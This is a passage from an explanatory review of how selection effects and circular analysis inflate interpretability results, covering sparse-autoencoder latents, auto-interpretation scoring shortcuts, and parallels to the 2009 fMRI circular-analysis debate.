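# Selection effects and circular analysis in interpretability success stories

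## What does it mean for a unit to match a concept, and where can selection enter?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks through their internal parts. In many of its best-known results, researchers pick out one part of a model, look at the inputs that activate it, and report that it matches a human concept, such as Arabic script, a famous bridge or a bug in computer code. Each report can be true while the reports together give a wrong idea of how common good matches are. A selection effect is a difference between the cases researchers examine or report and the population those cases are taken to represent. Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose a case and to measure the property that guided the choice. Neuroscientists ran into both problems before AI researchers did.

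### Neurons, latents and their names

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called its activations. A neuron is one fixed position in this list, and it "fires" on a token when the number at that position is above zero.

Writing down what each neuron stands for mostly fails as a way to interpret a network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a very small language model in which a single neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If that is right, the unit to interpret is a direction in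 activation space, meaning a particular weighted mix of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and, on each input, an activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ that is zero or positive; $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction error and total activation, and the second penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues worked mainly with a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Training does not reward latents for making sense to people, so researchers have to check afterwards whether they do. Many papers call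 latents "features", but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the word has several other meanings. "Unit" is a convenient term for whatever a researcher is trying to interpret, whether a neuron, a latent or a direction.

To name a unit, researchers run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly the unit fires, and read the top of the list. If the top twenty passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, they call the unit the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so a language model now usually reads the passages and writes the description. A language model then receives only the description and predicts where the unit fires on other passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the unit's auto-interpretation score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang,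 2026) still treats this two-stage procedure as standard.

This procedure names a unit based only on when it fires, so the name gives no information about what the unit does to the model's output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) criticize the practice for this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to treat every such name as a hypothesis, and complain that the field has often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

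### Precision, recall and causal role

To match a concept cleanly, a unit must pass three tests. Precision is how often the concept is present when the unit fires, and recall is how often the unit fires when the concept is present. The third test, causal role, is whether changing the unit changes the model's behaviour in the way expected from the unit's name.

A latent might be named "starts with S" and tested on a text of 1,000 tokens, ten of which start with S. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses a small example of this kind, in which the latent fires on seven of the ten and misses "short", "small" and "sound". We assume it fires on nothing else and compare it with a second, less selective latent.

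| Latent | Tokens on which it fires | Of these, tokens starting with S | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7/7 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% |
| B | 20 | 10 | 10/20 = 50% | 10/10 = 100% |

Neither latent is a clean match, though A would look like one to anyone reading the passages where it fires. For the causal test, a researcher sets latent A to zero on the word "sand" and asks the model for the word's first letter. If the name is right, the model should get worse at this task but not at unrelated ones.

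The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues shows how the tests work on a real model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. This precision depends on the threshold, since it is 25% where the latent barely fires and 98% where it fires strongly. Recall is incomplete, because in a random sample the latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. To test causal role, the team subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse.

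Terminology varies between papers. Bricken and colleagues write "specificity" for precision and "sensitivity" for recall. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, swap the meanings of precision and recall because they grade the description as a prediction about the neuron. They drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 in the language model GPT-2 XL whose machine-written descriptions had very high scores. By the definitions in the table above, average recall was 64% and average precision was 50%.

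Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no effect. A concept can be readable from a unit that the model doesn't use for anything related. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly distinguishes latents that follow the input from those that affect the output. So a better score on the other two tests can't replace the causal test.

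### How a unit can pass on precision and fail on recall

The missing "short" in the small example comes from a real case. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A second latent, specific to "short", fires instead. Switching off this second latent removed much of the model's preference for the letter S, but it had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

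This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when fewer latents are active. "Short" always starts with S, so representing both features separately takes two active latents. The SAE can get the same reconstruction with one by folding the S direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general S latent at zero. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and reproduced it in a toy setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the broader feature stopped firing wherever the narrower one was present.

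*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds that absorption accounts for only 19% of the tokens that first-letter latents miss. It also reports an "s" latent with precision 0.76 and recall 0.77.

Units are usually named from a list of their top-activating passages. This list can expose poor precision, but it can't show a miss because it contains only passages on which the unit fired. The auto-interpretation score can also fail to reveal misses, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. In the example, a hypothetical neuron is described as "years 2000 and 2001" but fires only on "2000". The scoring procedure they examined used ten texts, five with top activations and five random ones. Only a random text that mentions 2001 could reveal the mistake. If one text in a thousand does, the chance of catching it is about 0.5%, so the description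 will usually get a perfect score.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often latents fail to fire on texts resembling those that activate them. For each latent, a language model wrote ten such texts, and they counted how many made the latent fire. Of 1,347 latents with auto-interpretation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't seem to explain these failures, since human raters found 79% of the texts that had failed to trigger a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples. The study shows that the failure occurs among well-scored latents, but its 6% figure can't be extended to the whole dictionary, because it excluded nearly four fifths of its initial 10,000 latents, either for firing too rarely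 or for not firing on shortened versions of their own examples.

### Existence, prevalence and reliability

A report of a clean unit can support three different claims. The existence claim is that the model contains at least one clean unit. The prevalence claim is that most units, or some stated share, are clean. The reliability claim is that a method will usually find a clean unit when applied to a new model or a new concept.

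An existence claim does not depend on how extensive the search was. If a researcher examines a million latents and finds one that passes all three tests, the claim holds, provided the tests are sound. But claims about prevalence or reliability need a denominator that includes the failures.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports a dictionary with roughly 12 million latents that ever fire. If only one in ten thousand of these were clean, the dictionary would still hold 1,200 clean latents, more than enough to fill any paper with impressive examples. Those examples would be genuine, but they would be compatible with almost any prevalence of clean latents.

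Reliability has a different denominator, the number of attempts. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but when Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary for a latent matching each borough, they found one for about 60%. If they had reported only the boroughs they found, the existence claim would have been just as strong, but readers couldn't have calculated the reliability. Nor does one of these claims imply the other. A dictionary could consist mostly of clean latents for punctuation and place names and have none for the one concept a safety researcher needs. For example, Sharkey and colleagues write that SAEs trained on general text tend to lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests.

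Both Anthropic teams distinguish the claims. Bricken and colleagues call their detailed case studies an "existence proof" and use other data to argue separately that the typical latent is interpretable. Templeton and colleagues present their four opening examples as evidence only that interpretable latents exist, and use random samples of latents for broader claims. But their list of key results includes the line "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". Because that sentence has no quantifier, readers can take it as any of the three claims, as can researchers who cite it later.

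### Four points of selection, from model to paper

*Scaling Monosemanticity* is unusually open about its choices, so it is a good project to follow from start to finish. None of the choices described below were misconduct, and most were sensible for a team whose main question was whether SAEs would work on a large model at all.

Selection begins with the choice of where to train the SAEs. The team used only the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) at the middle layer, because this took less compute than the alternatives and they expected the middle layer to contain interesting, abstract features. They trained three SAEs there, the largest with 34 million latents, far too many to inspect, so they searched with targeted prompts. They wrote a sentence about a concept, found the latents that fired most strongly on it, read those latents' machine-written labels,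 and used contrasting prompts to discard latents that fired on everything. This kind of search finds the best available candidate for a concept someone has already chosen, so it misses latents that match no concept anyone thought to ask about.

Researchers also have to choose how to analyse the model, including the weight of the sparsity penalty, the scale on which a language model grades each match, and the strength of each intervention. To test whether latents played a causal role, the team "clamped" them at artificial values. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent clamped at ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge; other demonstrations used factors from two to twenty. A clamp that strong shows that the direction can change the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on the latent at ordinary levels. Switching the latent off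 where it normally fires is a better test of that. Ronge and colleagues repeated this kind of steering on the open model Llama 3.1 and found it sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. A complete set of defensible choices is called a specification, and a paper normally shows the results of one or a few.

Testing a unit on the same data used to choose or describe it can make the unit look better than it is. When the best of many candidates is scored on the data used to choose it, the score is inflated, partly by accidents in those data. Held-out data, which play no part in choosing or describing the unit, would rule out this problem. To measure precision, Templeton and colleagues had another model grade roughly 1,000 activations of each showcase latent, but these came from the SAE's training dataset, as did the top twenty passages that suggested the latents' names. It is unclear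 how much this matters with such a large training set, and the team did use held-out activations to compare random latents with random neurons. The steering tests are also partly protected, since SAE training never uses a latent's effect on the output. Reusing data is the only problem on this list that can weaken even an existence claim, because it casts doubt on the individual case.

The last point where selection can enter is the choice of what to publish. Templeton and colleagues chose their four opening latents because they had straightforward interpretations, and warn that these are not representative. Later they trace how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, through latents for Bryant, Los Angeles, California and capitals, and they call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With a different comparison answer, the same analysis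 could find vaguer latents related to trivia questions, and some other prompts showed no interesting intermediate steps. Bricken and colleagues make the same admission about their case studies. These disclosures help careful readers of the original papers, but summaries and talks rarely include them. No single paper can disclose the projects that found nothing tidy and were never written up. Positive results are published more often than negative ones, and this publication bias can distort the literature even when every paper in it is candid.

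## How does choosing and testing on the same data distort results?

In 2009, neuroscientists argued about circular analysis in brain scan studies. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a rough proxy for neural activity, in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers can't discuss every voxel in a paper, so they search for those that respond to, for example, faces, and analyse them in detail. Searching an SAE's dictionary for the latent that best tracks a concept is much the same. In both cases a researcher measures many candidates, each with some noise, and keeps a few.

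### Selective reporting and distorted estimates

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, distinguish selective reporting from circular analysis. In selective reporting, each result is accurate but readers see an unrepresentative set. Circular analysis distorts the results themselves, making effects come out too large and significance tests give false positives more often than they should. The paper compares selective reporting to choosing which photographs go into a report, and circular analysis to retouching them, although most researchers who do circular analysis don't realise it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suspect that selective reporting may have no solution, and they concentrate on circular analysis, which does have one.

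The distortion comes from noise: the accidents that helped a unit win the search are still there when the same data supply its final score. But some selection is harmless. The condition concerns the null hypothesis $H_0$, the assumption that the effect under test is absent. If $T$ is the test statistic, selection does no damage when

$$P(T \mid \text{selected}, H_0) = P(T \mid H_0)$$

The condition is that, if there were no effect, knowing that a voxel had passed selection would not help predict its test score. Choosing voxels from an anatomical atlas meets this condition, but choosing voxels that respond more to faces than to houses and then testing for that same difference in the same scans does not.

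### Two demonstrations

Kriegeskorte and colleagues first tried a common analysis on real brain scans. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers tested whether a classifier could identify the object's category and the volunteer's task from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They used all the scanning runs to choose voxels, keeping any that distinguished at least one pair of conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained the classifier on odd-numbered runs and tested it on even-numbered ones. Although the training and test runs were separate, the test runs had already influenced which voxels the classifier used.

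The classifier identified both category and task with more than 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. When the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers, they got equivalent results. They then chose voxels using data independent of the test runs, and accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for task also dropped to chance, while accuracy for category fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The circular analysis had exaggerated a real category effect and produced a task effect where none was detectable, and nobody could have told the two apart from the original accuracies.

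The second demonstration is subtler because the region is real and the search is statistically rigorous. The researchers simulated a brain volume of 18,000 voxels, with a block of 100 voxels in the middle that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They searched for voxels more active in A than in D, correcting for the number of places searched, and found the block in the right place. They then averaged the selected voxels and compared A with B on the same data. Although the true difference was zero, the test was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations and at the 0.01 level in 9, when a valid test would give about 5 and 1.

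A voxel at the edge of the region is more likely to be included if noise has raised its response to A, so the region as a whole seems to respond more strongly to A than to B. The correction makes researchers unlikely to report a region where there is none, but noise still affects where they draw the region's boundary.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues expect larger distortions when a search has more candidates, when the candidates are noisier, and when researchers can pick scattered voxels instead of one connected region. Latents have no spatial neighbours to constrain the choice, so by this reasoning a dictionary search is one of the riskier kinds.

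To see how common the practice was, the team read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that these papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not rest on the distorted number and they could not measure the size of each distortion. They did point out that circularity creates an incentive by making results look more like the hypothesis, and so more attractive to authors, reviewers and editors.

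### Brain–behaviour correlations and the replies

The better-known dispute began with numbers that looked too good. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from a standard result about measurement error. If two measures are unreliable, the correlation between them should be lower than the correlation between the underlying traits:

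$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Vul and colleagues (2009) put the reliability of personality scales at about 0.8 and of fMRI measures at about 0.7. Even a perfect underlying relationship should then give a measured correlation of at most about 0.74. Yet one study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region, and another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the brain's response to angry speech.

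Vul and colleagues collected 55 such papers and asked the authors how they had calculated the correlations. Of the 53 teams that answered, 28 had correlated every voxel with the behavioural measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. Vul and colleagues then simulated this procedure with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. In a sample that small, only correlations above about 0.7 pass a threshold of p < 0.01, so the reported figure has to be high even if brain activity is unrelated to the behaviour. They also applied the procedure to stock market data, correlating the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 securities over ten trading days. When they averaged the securities that passed a high threshold, they got a correlation of −0.87.

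Circularity can also create a false contrast. One study in their sample reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and that another region showed the reverse. But the researchers had picked the insula voxel for its correlation in men and the other voxel for its correlation in women. Only one correlation in each comparison had been selected for being high, so noise alone could have produced the same pattern.

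The published replies disagreed about how large the inflation was and whether it mattered, but none defended the inflated correlations as accurate. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that the criticised studies had searched the whole brain for reliable correlations in a single valid step, and that plotting the data afterwards was only description. They put the bias at about 0.12. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, likewise distinguished inference (is there an effect, and where?) from estimation (how large is it?). They added that the 0.74 ceiling applies to the population correlation. With 25 people, a sample correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, so an observed 0.9 is compatible with a true 0.7.

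That last objection seems right, but it doesn't make the reported numbers valid measures of strength, and some researchers had used them that way. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"*, quote a paper that treated a circular estimate of the variance explained by a brain region, 74%, as comparable to the 16% explained by a questionnaire. They also reject the 0.12 figure because it comes from comparing the averages of different studies. The only reanalysis they knew of, which used independent data, lowered one correlation from about 0.81 to about 0.56, reducing the variance explained from 66% to 31%.

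The reply I would take most seriously as a correction comes from a critic who thought Vul and colleagues were too mild.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and researchers test ten regions in 20 people at p < 0.005. The analysis isn't circular, because they chose the regions in advance from anatomy. But each test has only a 13% chance of detecting the effect, and only a sample correlation of about 0.6 or more counts as significant. In Yarkoni's simulation, the significant correlations averaged 0.69. Anyone who reports or remembers only the significant regions will overestimate the effect, even though every test was unbiased.

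Vul and colleagues accepted that the largest correlations came from the smallest studies. They see circular analysis as a version of the file-drawer problem, in which null results go unpublished, except that the unreported results come from thousands of voxels within the same analysis. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, also treats it as ordinary selection bias, neither new nor unique to fMRI.

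Kriegeskorte, Vul and three other participants in the debate later co-wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that slight distortions are common and severe errors less common. They still disagreed about whether such estimates should ever be published. Studies with larger samples have since made correlations of 0.8 look even less likely. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* cites a study of 884 people in which the highest correlation between resting brain activity and personality was 0.27, and another of 5,216 people in which correlations between brain structure and two cognitive tests were all below 0.20. These studies measured different things from the 2009 papers, so they are not replications.

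Circular analysis misestimates the size of an effect. Calling a unit a clean match is a claim about size, because it requires high precision and recall. The defence that a search only shows where an effect exists is therefore less useful for clean matches than for brain mapping, where it is fair.

### The best of 16,384 noise units

The same arithmetic applies to a dictionary. Suppose an SAE has $N = 16{,}384$ latents, none of them related to a certain concept. A researcher labels $n = 100$ texts for the concept, correlates each latent's activation with the labels, and keeps the latent with the highest correlation.

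For a single latent, the correlation is roughly normal with mean zero and standard error $1/\sqrt{n} = 0.1$. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore four standard errors out, which happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000. With 16,384 latents, the expected number at or above 0.4 is about 0.5, so a maximum near 0.4 is unremarkable. The extreme-value approximation for the largest of $N$ independent normal draws gives the expected maximum more exactly:

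$$E[r_{\max}] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(a - \frac{\ln\ln N + \ln 4\pi}{2a} + \frac{\gamma}{a}\right), \qquad a = \sqrt{2\ln N},\quad \gamma \approx 0.577$$

Here $a$ is 4.41, the second term is 0.55 and the third is 0.13. The bracket comes to 3.99, and the expected maximum is 0.40. On 100 fresh texts, the winning latent has an expected correlation of zero because it is a noise unit, and its measured correlation will usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2.

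The table varies both numbers. The smallest $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer Bricken and colleagues studied, and the largest is the size of the biggest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained.

| Noise units searched | 100 texts | 400 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 16,384 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 34 million | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The approximation slightly overestimates the values in the left-hand column because a correlation can't exceed 1; the 0.55 should be nearer 0.52. It also assumes that units are independent. If near-copies reduce the number of distinct latents to a tenth of the dictionary's size, the 0.40 falls to 0.34.

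The number of units affects the best noise correlation much less than the number of texts does. Increasing the units from 16,384 to 34 million, about two-thousandfold, raises that correlation by less than half, while using four times as many texts halves it. This helps interpretability research, since text is easy to obtain. It also means that noise alone can't explain a correlation of 0.9 across 100 texts when the concept appears in about half of them.

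Chance matches are likely when a concept is rare. Suppose the concept appears in only two of the 100 texts, and each latent fires on exactly two texts picked at random. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so about three of the 16,384 latents will fire on exactly the right two. Each would have perfect precision and recall on these data, but only by chance. SAE latents fire rarely by design, and many of the concepts that interest researchers are also rare, so it is worth checking how many texts contain the concept.

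Noise can also hide a real match. If one latent has a true correlation of 0.3 with the concept, its measured correlation will be higher than that of every noise unit in fewer than one in five samples of 100 texts, so the researcher would usually pick the wrong latent.

The more tests a researcher runs, the more likely it is that some succeed by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. A famous example is a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show activity. The two standard ways to control the problem are to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false positive, or the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the reported results. The simplest family-wise method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 16,384 latents and 100 texts, a correlation must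 then reach about 0.43 to count as significant.

A correction like this addresses whether a correlation exists, but it doesn't correct the estimate of its size. The latent with a true correlation of 0.3 can pass only in samples where chance raises its measured correlation to 0.43 or more, so its score is too high whenever it passes. A stricter threshold increases the exaggeration among the units that pass.

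### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to select units by a statistic that is independent of the test. This keeps all the data in use, but independence is easy to get wrong. A researcher might choose voxels by their total response to A and B and then test the difference between A and B. The sum and the difference look unrelated. If the researcher has $n_A$ measurements of A and $n_B$ of B, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance between the estimated sum and the estimated difference is

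$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_A} - \frac{1}{n_B}\right)$$

Choosing voxels with a high total response to conditions A and B, then comparing A with B on the same data, biases the comparison unless both conditions have equal amounts of data. With more data on A, the estimate for B is noisier, so the selection favours voxels where noise has raised B, which biases the comparison towards B. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore want researchers to demonstrate that the selection and the test are independent, not assume it. They also suggest running the complete analysis on random data. If this produces an effect, the analysis has a problem, but finding no effect doesn't prove that it is sound.

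Selective inference keeps the same data for both steps and adjusts the test for the way the unit was chosen. Suppose a researcher examines any latent with a correlation above 0.30 on 100 texts and finds one at 0.32. For a latent named in advance, the chance of reaching 0.32 by luck is about 0.0007. But this latent would not have been examined at all below 0.30, and the chance of passing 0.30 by luck is 0.00135. The right comparison is the ratio:

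$$P(r \ge 0.32 \mid r \ge 0.30) = \frac{0.00069}{0.00135} \approx 0.51$$

The evidence that looked overwhelming is about as informative as a coin toss once the selection is modelled. Modelling it requires the researcher to write down the selection rule exactly, which is possible for a fixed threshold but very hard for someone who browsed a dictionary until something looked interesting. In 2009 Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no study in their field that had done this, and thought it would probably take simulation.

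*Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging* (Lindquist and Gelman, 2009) proposes estimating all the correlations together in a multilevel model, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average and pulls noisy estimates furthest. If true correlations across a dictionary had a standard deviation of 0.05 around zero, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, an observed correlation of 0.40 would shrink by a factor of $0.05^2/(0.05^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.2$, to 0.08. The result depends on the assumed spread of true correlations. A simple bell curve would badly underrate the few excellent latents in a dictionary with thousands of irrelevant ones, so Lindquist and Gelman suggest a mixture of a spike near zero and a wider distribution. They acknowledge that their simplest version also ignores the correlations between voxels.

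The most straightforward remedy is data splitting, which means choosing units on one part of the data and scoring them on the rest. It works for any selection rule, even a vague one, provided nobody goes back to the search after seeing the test results. The two parts must also have independent noise. Consecutive brain images share noise, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues split scans by whole runs. The equivalent for text would be to keep all passages from a document in the same part.

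Holding out data for testing weakens the search. With 200 labelled texts, a latent with a true correlation of 0.3 would beat the best of 16,384 noise units about six times in ten. If half the texts are set aside for testing, that drops to fewer than one in five. Cross-validation recovers some of the loss by rotating which part is held out, but the researcher has to repeat the selection in every round. Choosing units once on all the data and cross-validating afterwards repeats the mistake that gave 90% accuracy on random numbers. Different rounds may also pick different units, so the result measures how well the search works, not how good any one unit is.

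Collecting a second set of brain scans can be expensive. In the joint paper, Nichols objects to requiring a second group of volunteers for every study because research budgets are too limited. Running a language model on another million tokens costs very little, so the main expense in testing a latent on fresh text is labelling the text.

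## Do interpretability studies test units on the data used to find them?

Some studies do, though researchers now commonly test on text they held back from the search. This solves only part of the problem, because the held-back text can be so similar to the search text that a bad match between a unit and a concept goes unnoticed. Researchers usually either start with a unit and look for the concept it matches, or start with a concept and search thousands of units for the best match.

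### From a unit to a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard way to describe units automatically. They applied it to about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, in four steps:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record how strongly each neuron fires on each token. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the sample was 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens.
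2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly, along with the activations, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a language model only the description and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some test excerpts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the neuron's score.

Newer pipelines keep this outline, but *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) explains that many replace the third step with a simpler task. In detection, the language model predicts whether a passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens do. The pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also bases descriptions on passages from several levels of activation, not just the top.

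Selection and testing share data if a passage used to write a latent's description is also used to test that description. Suppose the top five passages for a latent all happen to come from shipping contracts. GPT-4 might describe the latent as "shipping contracts", and that description will do well on those five passages even if the latent fires on all kinds of legal language.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found an overlap of this sort in delphi, an open-source tool for describing and scoring latents. The tool uses the same random seed to draw the passages for describing a latent and the passages for testing the description, so ten of the 50 test passages for every latent were also in the describing model's input. This probably raises scores only slightly. If a description fits 80% of the new passages and all ten of the old ones, its score rises from 80% to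 84%.

It is also circular to choose the best-described units by their scores and then cite those scores as evidence of quality, because some of the highest of 300,000 scores will be high partly by chance.

### Scoring without the description

Even without any overlap, the way a pipeline builds its test passages can reveal the answers. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 small, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website of units and their descriptions. Most activating passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation fell on the middle token, because the pipeline had cut the passage around it. The pipeline highlighted the tokens that fired in these passages. In non-activating passages, it highlighted arbitrary tokens, and almost never the middle one.

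This makes it possible to ignore the description and answer "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted. That rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Counting the highlights gave 0.969, because non-activating passages had 3.6 highlights on average and activating passages had 1.9.

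Neuronpedia doesn't store the highlights, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code was used. If the highlights in non-activating passages were placed at random instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the language models. The counting rule doesn't depend on where the highlights were.

The data released by Bills and colleagues contain a different cue, because each neuron's five top-activating test passages come first in the file. Chen predicted activity on every token of those five passages and none elsewhere. Across 400 neurons, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. GPT-4 wasn't given the order, so it can't have used this cue. But the result means that a method can get a competitive score by telling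 active passages from inactive ones, without identifying which tokens matter.

It is less clear whether language models exploit the fuzzing cues. The models were usually right where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such passages per model. Chen also compared 49 latents' scores on the stored passages with their scores on ordinary web text cut at random points, using predictions from a commercial model called Jev. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the ranking of the latents stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.73). The web passages were also longer and included a larger share on which the latent might not fire, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. On this evidence, the shortcuts are a bigger problem for claims about how interpretable latents are than for claims about how they rank.

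Two of Chen's controls would be easy for other studies to copy. Giving Jev the description of a different latent cut its score on the web text to 0.013, so it must have been using the descriptions there. For the other control, Chen trained a small model on the stored passages of 360 latents. It scored 0.526 on 100 latents it had not seen, and a copy trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. Readers can learn little about a description from a score of 0.5 on such passages unless they know what score is possible without one.

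### From a concept to a unit

Searches in the other direction start with texts labelled for a concept. The researcher measures every unit on these texts, keeps the one or few that best predict the labels, and reports their accuracy. Often the researcher then tries to steer the model with those units. If the accuracy is measured on the texts used for the search, it is too high because it is the best of many results, as the previous section explains. Data can also leak through any setting the researcher adjusts after seeing test results, such as how many units to keep or how strongly to steer.

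Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. They asked models trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using every neuron's contribution. The classifier had an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. In each of six models, at most 0.035% of neurons had nonzero weights after training.

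The team tested these neurons on newly generated answers, including answers to web searches, biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist. The table compares their accuracy in two of the models with that of an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Half the test answers were hallucinations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model and neurons | Trivia | Web searches | Biomedical | Invented things |
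|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, selected | 83.6% | 68.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, random | 65.2% | 58.5% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, selected | 70.1% | 63.3% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 56.1% | 53.0% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

The selected neurons did better than the random ones in every model and on every type of question, except for Llama on questions about invented things. This is strong evidence against circularity. If the classifier had only fitted chance patterns in 2,000 trivia answers, we would have no reason to expect it to work on biomedical questions.

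A smaller overlap between selection and testing remains, because Gao and colleagues set the strength of the penalty by jointly maximising accuracy on held-out answers and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. Since they selected for good TriviaQA performance under suppression, they can't cite it as evidence that the neurons are unimportant for other abilities.

### Predictive neurons that are not unique

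Good accuracy on new questions shows that the selected neurons carry information about hallucination, but not that they are *the* hallucination neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search with stricter labels on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma. The search kept between two and ten of each model's 348,160 neurons of the relevant kind.

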